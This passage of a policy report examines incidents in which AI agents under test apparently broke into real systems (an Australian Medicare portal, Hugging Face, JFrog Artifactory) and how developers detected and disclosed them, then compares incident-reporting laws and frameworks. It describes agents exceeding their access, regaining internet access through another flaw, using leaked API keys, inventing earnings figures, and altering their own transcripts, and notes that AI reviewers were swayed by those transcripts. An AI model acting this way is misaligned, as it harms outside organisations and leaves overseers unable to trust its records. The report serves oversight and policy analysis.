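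JFrog also claims that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". It doesn't say which event it means, and its own dates are too vague to check the claim. The claim fits OpenAI's timeline if JFrog counted from the breakdown of Artifactory late on 4 July, which led to the discovery, but the repair took more than nine days if counted from 26 June, when the agents first took control. The agents also regained access to the internet on 8 July by exploiting a different flaw. JFrog has a commercial interest in presenting the episode as a success for fast repairs.

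### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned of this in September.

The delay is unusually well documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament in November. Information Age, a publication of the Australian Computer Society, used them to reconstruct the events. The table divides the time between the break-in and the warning to the Prime Minister's office into stages, using Australian dates.

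| Stage | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | At most 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 12 August at the latest to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to somebody at Services Australia seeing it | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| From seeing the email to taking the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
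| From taking the portal offline to telling the Prime Minister's office | 15 to 19 September | 4 days |

The first stage is OpenAI's detection lag and the second is its notification lag. If OpenAI discovered the break-in before 12 August, the detection lag was shorter and the notification lag longer, but the two still total 83 days. About 90% of the 92-day process therefore passed before OpenAI sent its email.

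#### OpenAI's delay

OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the delay and called the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. The government set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether the company had broken the law.

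A developer has good reason to check before it tells a government agency that an AI has broken into its server. A mistaken report wastes the agency's time, and a vague one may be of little use. But the flaw remained open while OpenAI checked, and anyone else who found it could have used it. A provisional warning in August would have let Services Australia take the portal offline while OpenAI finished investigating.

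OpenAI also made the warning easy to miss. It wrote to an address for public reports of security problems and called the matter a "security vulnerability". In the email, OpenAI did explain that one of its models had run commands on the server and read files. It also said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information, and offered a briefing. An agency that receives many reports of possible flaws might still not realise that this one described an actual break-in.

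#### The delay in Canberra

Services Australia did not detect the break-in during the 83 days before OpenAI's email, although the agent had acted on the agency's own server. The agency checked its public inbox only once a day. The email arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday, and the security team saw it on Friday afternoon. After the weekend, the team first tested whether the reported vulnerability existed, and confirmed it on Tuesday. It rated the impact as low but took the portal offline that evening.

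The agency briefed advisers to Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for it, at a regular meeting on 17 September, and she heard of the incident from them. Australia's AI Safety Institute became involved only on 19 September, after someone in Gallagher's office asked whether the agency had contacted it. Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, replied that the initial effort had gone into verifying and containing the problem.

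His priorities made sense for repairing one server, but OpenAI later said it had identified activity on several Australian government websites and services. The same agent had tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to the Medicare portal. A national body could have asked other agencies to search their records, which a single agency was less likely to do.

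The documents also show that the affected agency wanted some control over what became public. On 18 September, Gallagher's office asked whether OpenAI would report the break-in under its new schedule for disclosing incidents. McDonald wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. The agency may have needed time to secure the portal, but such an agreement would also have kept operators of similar websites uninformed for longer.

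### Searching old test records

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched stored transcripts of earlier tests and training for similar behaviour and found the Medicare break-in. According to Information Age, the review covered billions of runs. OpenAI had documented the Medicare case by 12 August and disclosed six other incidents in September.

This kind of search has an advantage over searching customers' conversations, because a developer controls its own tests and can keep complete records of them, including the agent's reasoning and every command it ran. The developer doesn't have to delete these records after 30 days or keep its staff from reading them to protect a customer's privacy, and it can search them again when it learns of a new kind of failure.

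The disadvantage is that somebody has to know what to look for. OpenAI says it became better at recognising such behaviour with hindsight. It had the record of the Medicare break-in from the day it happened, but apparently did not check it for such behaviour until another company had suffered a much larger attack. Hugging Face's detection of that attack may therefore have indirectly helped Australia find out about the Medicare break-in.

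Automated reading can also go wrong. METR had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the AI reviewers were often persuaded by the reasoning in the transcripts they were supposed to judge. The records themselves may also be inaccurate. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had made parts of the record differ from what they had done. These alterations were small, and METR doesn't suggest that they concealed a major attack, but a developer can't assume that its records are complete if the model could have changed them.

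Searching for incidents afterwards is also a poor substitute for noticing them at the time. OpenAI says the monitoring on its released products would have flagged the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe, though METR did not check this. If the claim is true, OpenAI was monitoring an unreleased and highly capable model less closely than the models it sells. OpenAI has since promised to monitor agents' reasoning and actions more widely during research.

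The search also found earlier activity at Hugging Face. On 13 and 26 May, agents had used Hugging Face users' access tokens that were already exposed on the internet. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack. It described the activity in its report of 26 August, 92 days after the second date. Because the tokens belonged to individual users, those users may have had a more direct interest in a warning than Hugging Face's own staff.

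### Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The Indian Express describes these incidents as smaller in scale than OpenAI's.

The timing suggests that one company's disclosure can prompt others to look for the same problem or publish what they already know. A rival that admits a similar incident a few weeks later risks less damage to its reputation than the first company did. Both developers disclosed voluntarily, so comparing their incident counts wouldn't show which one has safer tests. A company that searched its records thoroughly could report more incidents than one that didn't search.

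### Who noticed first

Hugging Face detected its intruders within days, while Services Australia had still not detected its intruder after 12 weeks. The size of the attacks probably explains much of the difference. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend and left thousands of traces. The company also had AI tools looking for unusual activity. At Services Australia, an agent briefly visited the Medicare portal, read some files and wrote a small test file.

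The time OpenAI took to notify affected organisations also varied widely. It told Hugging Face on the day it found evidence of a connection, and it told JFrog within a day of discovering that agents had taken control of Artifactory. It took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare case. OpenAI was a customer of both Hugging Face and JFrog, so it probably knew whom to contact, and both cases were urgent for OpenAI. The Medicare case came out of a review of old records, and OpenAI had no such relationship with the agency. There are too few cases to tell which of these differences mattered most.

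OpenAI's warning to Hugging Face was less useful than the notification lag of under a day implies. By the time OpenAI got in touch on 20 July, Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and replaced the credentials that agents had taken, so it learned only who had attacked it. A short notification lag helps the affected organisation to limit the damage only if the detection lag is also short.

The table gives the developer's detection lag and notification lag in each case.

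| Organisation affected | Date of the act | Who noticed first | Developer's detection lag | Notification lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 9 days | Same day |
| JFrog, through OpenAI's copy of its software | 26 June | OpenAI | 9 days, or 1 day if the alert of 27 June counts | 1 day, or 9 days if the alert of 27 June counts |
| A customer of Modal | 9 July | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; Modal knew within 20 days of the act |
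| Services Australia | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | At most 54 days | At least 29 days |

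## Incident-reporting rules and their first results

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it found a connection, but took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare break-in. No general US law sets a deadline for such notices. As Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, developers have no broad federal duty to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour if it hasn't yet caused concrete harm. A bill in Congress would require such disclosure.

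Some older rules apply to companies of any kind. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of their personal information, but these laws usually don't apply when an AI agent breaks into a server and finds no personal information.

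### What the new laws require

Several newer laws deal specifically with AI incidents. Articles 73 and 26 of the EU's AI Act cover only *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

| Rule | Start | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Does it require telling customers or victims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | No |
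| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | A state office | 72 hours; separate rule for imminent danger | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | State authorities | 72 hours | No such duty reported |
| EU, Article 55 | August 2025 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No |
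| EU, Article 73 | December 2027 for most uses | Companies that sell high-risk systems | National authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest or most disruptive cases | No |
| EU, Article 26 | December 2027 for most uses | Deployers of high-risk systems | The system's seller first, then authorities | Immediately for a serious incident | The seller, but not victims |

California's law covers *critical safety incidents*. The statute, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

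1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

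A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The state may share them with other agencies, and from 2027 it must produce an annual summary without company names, so a hospital can't tell from the summary whether an incident involved the model it uses. Confidential reports may help the regulator, but they give customers little reason to change their opinion of a particular developer.

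New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its incident categories, summarised in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, closely resemble California's. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that Illinois will also use essentially the same definition. Members of the public will also be able to report incidents under New York's act, but they can't sue under it, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

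The EU's definition of a *serious incident* is broader in some respects. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It applies whether an AI system causes these directly or indirectly, and it has no minimum of 50 victims.

Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed in full, does. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm, counted from when they become aware of the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

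### Two test cases

Two cases make the definitions easier to compare. In the first, an AI agent breaks into a company's server, but nobody is hurt and no critical service stops. In the second, a chatbot keeps giving harmful answers, such as made-up potassium levels.

| Rule | Intrusion without injury or critical disruption | Harmful pattern in chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | No, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that meets the fourth category | Almost certainly not |
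| Article 55 | Doubtful under the Act; yes under the EU's non-binding guidance if the breach is serious | Only if the answers lead to serious harm or breach fundamental-rights duties |
| Article 73 | Unlikely | As under Article 55, but only for high-risk systems |
| Article 26 | Unlikely | Yes for high-risk systems, possibly before anyone is harmed |

California's fourth category fits the intrusion best because it doesn't require injury. An agent that hid the break-in from its developer's monitors might qualify, even during a test of hacking skills, since such a test isn't necessarily designed to provoke deception. But the developer would have to conclude that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta write that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met the states' definition.

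The state laws fit the chatbot even less well. False answers aren't among the forms of catastrophic risk, and even a patient's death would be reportable only if a model that writes a wrong number could be considered out of control. Under Article 55, a death that the answers contributed to could be reportable, but the developer would have to learn of the death and connect it with the chatbot, and developers rarely see medical outcomes.

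Article 26 comes closest to closing the knowledge gap between deployers and their suppliers. A deployer with reason to think that a high-risk system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the seller and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the system. A bank that noticed its hiring software rejecting qualified applicants because of their ethnicity would have to report it even if no applicant had complained.

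However, the bank's duty is to warn the company that sold the software, which may have built it on another company's model. The Act doesn't expressly require the seller to pass the warning to the model's developer. Many hospital systems also count as medical devices, whose makers report most injuries under separate rules. An ordinary chatbot may not count as high-risk.

Deployers can also learn about a fault from the seller. If a seller finds that its high-risk system breaches the Act, Article 20 will require it to correct, withdraw or recall the system and, where applicable, inform deployers. This notice could be more useful to a hospital or bank than the seller's confidential incident report.

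### When the clock starts

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery of the incident. In New York, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer that spends a month deciding whether an event meets the definition could report later in New York than in California, even though New York's deadline is shorter.

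A reporting deadline might have shortened the delay in the Medicare case. OpenAI noticed the break-in within 54 days, and its email reached Services Australia about 12 weeks after the break-in. If a rule had required OpenAI to notify the agency within 15 days of discovery, the total delay would have been at most 69 days. With a 72-hour limit, it would have been at most 57 days, provided OpenAI had determined immediately that it had to report. Neither limit would have made OpenAI notice the break-in sooner, and under the state laws it would have reported to a US authority rather than to Services Australia.

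To shorten the detection lag, a law would have to require monitoring or regular searches of test records. A reporting duty on its own might discourage such searches, because a developer could avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI introduced its own reporting rules after criticism that it had not disclosed an incident. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki that spring, and that OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

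OpenAI also said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had signed the EU code, which contains reporting deadlines. The code does set a standard for serious incidents, but the takeover of an abandoned wiki might not qualify as one.

On 16 September, OpenAI published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports. It defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then examine what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and assign the case to a track:

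| Track | Kind of case | When OpenAI aims to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, or "slow track" | Complex, generally involving third parties | No fixed deadline; an initial notice may come first |

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee whose request for disclosure fails can take it to senior leadership. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the published reports are to describe the event, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour. OpenAI still decides which cases to publish, so outsiders can't check whether it applies its criteria consistently.

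The framework could nonetheless give integrators earlier warnings. OpenAI admitted that it had often waited to combine several cases in one report, or had put them in a new model's system card. It now intends to publish before fully explaining or correcting a behaviour, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*.

In one of the first incidents reported, a user asked a model for earnings figures. The model searched public code for exposed API keys and used them without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it invented them and presented them as data from the requested source. A bank that uses a similar agent could respond to the report by checking figures against their source and restricting the agent's internet access.

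OpenAI said it had observed the six cases over the previous six months, but the earliest case dates from October 2025. Several months may therefore have passed before anyone at the company noticed it. OpenAI also warned that the reports describe individual cases and don't measure how often misalignment occurs, so the bank couldn't use them to estimate its own risk.

### How long those affected should wait

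The slow track covers the cases where outsiders have the most at stake, but it has no fixed deadline. According to Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been on this track. The Medicare break-in presumably would have been too. OpenAI published the framework six days after emailing Services Australia, yet its six reports don't appear to mention the break-in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

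OpenAI has sound reasons not to publish everything immediately. An early account can be wrong. METR, for example, rejected OpenAI's first explanation of why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A public report might also help attackers by describing a flaw in another company's server before that company has fixed it.

These reasons apply much less to a private warning, in which the sender can say which facts are still uncertain. Security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw, then wait about 90 days before they publish it. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti, quoted in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, would similarly often tell a program's users before the public.

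Waiting also does harm that a fuller report can't undo. While the developer investigates, stolen credentials may still work and the affected organisation may delete the logs it would need for its own investigation. A false alarm, by contrast, usually takes up a few days of staff time. A short deadline for telling the affected organisation and a longer one for publication would reflect this difference.

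OpenAI has partly accepted this argument. According to Fischer and Presta, it apologised for its handling of the Australian case and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting for its investigation to end. A faster warning could still have gone unread among hoaxes. Tom's Hardware reports that Australia's public service minister said the inbox OpenAI used was prone to them.

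### Enforcement and new proposals

The first EU dispute concerns the Hugging Face attack. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The investigation became public in October 2026.

It's unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The attack caused no death, injury or critical disruption, so it arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but this guidance isn't binding. If OpenAI disputes the guidance, the case could determine whether developers must report intrusions that cause no physical harm. If the guidance is rejected, the EU would have to change the definition or rely on developers' promises under the code.

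California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that the company tested advanced models without proper safeguards and oversight, according to Grande (2026). It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and alleges at least 80 other cyber incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The state still has to prove these allegations. Because they focus on how OpenAI ran its tests, the case may clarify a developer's duty of care more than its duty to report.

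Customers and affected companies may still learn about incidents that no reporting rule required OpenAI to disclose, if the state obtains OpenAI's internal records and can use them in open court. They would probably learn of them long after the events.

An Australian government taskforce is reviewing how agencies respond to AI-related cyber incidents, and its findings will inform planned legislation on AI standards, according to Tom's Hardware. Australia has not yet proposed a specific reporting rule. The attorney general's office in Washington State has a more concrete proposal, under which organisations that use AI would inform residents if an AI agent gains unauthorised access to their personal information, according to Riley (2026). Victims would learn of the access directly, but the proposal would not cover unauthorised access to a server that holds no personal information, or a chatbot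 that gives harmful answers.

### How long disclosure has taken

Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, has counted 59 publicly reported incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. The incidents took place between July 2025 and September 2026 and ranged from agents escaping test environments to attacks through software suppliers. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew.

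This interval includes the time before detection, any investigation and the wait before publication, so it doesn't show which stage took longest. It also doesn't show when victims received a private warning. In the Hugging Face case, the victim published first, before it knew who had attacked it.

The count includes only incidents that became public. Manifold's ledger had a cut-off date of 30 October, so it could include an incident from late September only if somebody disclosed it within about five weeks. Slower disclosures from that month are missing, which lowers the median delay. Manifold also sells security products, so it benefits from attention to security failures. The median is useful for describing known cases, but the typical delay across all incidents could be very different.

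Only 12% of the disclosures (about seven of the 59) gave the exact model and version. Without those details, a company may not know whether its own agent uses the same model. About a quarter fully explained the root cause, which an integrator needs to know to decide whether to retrain staff, restrict the agent's access or change models.

Publicity sometimes leads developers to disclose incidents when reporting rules don't. OpenAI acknowledged a break-in at RubyGems, a software package repository, only after outsiders had reported it, according to CNA. Fischer and Presta write that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google disclosed this publicly almost two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

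### Reports from users and deployers

Most of these rules deal with what developers know. Users and deployers also need a way to tell developers about failures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists support tickets, reporting forms, regulators and the press among the ways the company may learn of a safety incident. OpenAI then investigates and decides whether it is legally required to report the incident to the authorities or should contact anyone else. The framework doesn't commit OpenAI to informing other customers who use the same model.

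Software vulnerabilities have a more established reporting route. They can receive a number in the public CVE catalogue, where companies can look up flaws in software they use. OpenAI aims to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but its *CVE assignment policy* excludes model behaviour such as hallucinations and refers people to other channels. If a hospital reported that a model had invented a potassium level, the report would therefore not create a CVE entry that other hospitals could find.

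*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a broader system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Reports would follow a standard form, which would make it easier to reproduce a problem and judge its severity. Developers would accept reports on many kinds of flaw and give legal protection to researchers who follow agreed rules. A coordination centre would send each report to the companies it concerns, because the same flaw may affect several models and the products built on them.

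The coordination centre could connect a deployer with developers other than its own supplier, which Article 26 does not do. But it would need staff to assess reports, and if a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, they can submit more complaints than any team can read. For some reports, the staff would also need the original prompts, which a hospital may not be allowed to share.

*Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (Gailmard, Spence and Ho, 2025) recommends that governments collect reports of harm from deployed AI. It draws on reporting systems in medicine, transport and cybersecurity, and suggests that governments start small and expand later. An AI reporting system could combine isolated cases from many hospitals, including those that run an open-weight model without the developer's knowledge.

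California's Office of Emergency Services already accepts reports from anyone, but only of critical safety incidents. It must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. The law also requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them, but doesn't require them to reply.

### What medicine and aviation show

Even reporting systems that have existed for decades can miss most of the harm. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that typically about 94% of adverse reactions went unreported.

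Products are hard to compare by their number of incident reports because users report failures at different rates. Suppose one chatbot gives 1,000 harmful answers and users report 6% of them, while another gives 400 and users report 20%. The first receives 60 reports and the second 80, although the first gave more than twice as many harmful answers. A developer with an easy reporting form could look worse than a rival that hides its form. Reports are more useful for finding new kinds of failure than for measuring how common they are.

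The US encourages aviation safety reports by reducing the risk to the people who make them. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, separately from the regulator that punishes violations. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though accidents and crimes don't qualify. NASA removes names before it publishes reports, and it sends alerts about hazards to those who can correct them. AI incident reports in California are also confidential, but the state's law doesn't provide for similar alerts to customers.

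Legal protection can't help people report an error they haven't noticed. A pilot often knows that the aircraft flew at the wrong altitude, but a doctor may not notice when an AI model invents a potassium level.

Incident-reporting rules may also need to require reports to the manufacturer. Under US rules for medical devices, hospitals must tell both the regulator and the manufacturer about deaths that a device may have caused, and must generally report serious injuries to the manufacturer. If the device contains a model from another developer, the manufacturer is again the integrator, and the model's developer depends on it to pass the information on.

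### Sharing between companies

Developers can also warn one another. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a developer that appears to be OpenAI answers yes when asked whether it uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. The answer doesn't show how many reports it receives or what it changes as a result.

Companies can exchange such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025, the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also host other companies' models, so hosts may receive some of this information through the forum.

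The forum is for companies that develop frontier models, so hospitals and banks are not members. It concentrates on serious threats to public safety and national security. A warning about a model that helps attackers break into servers would fit that focus much better than one about a model that invents laboratory values.

Some deployers take part in AI Incident Sharing, a separate initiative started in 2024 by MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. The initiative circulates anonymised reports among trusted contributors, and its early partners included the bank JPMorgan Chase and the hospital company HCA Healthcare. But it mainly concerns attacks on AI systems, so if a hospital's chatbot invents a potassium level without being attacked, the hospital may still have to warn other hospitals itself.
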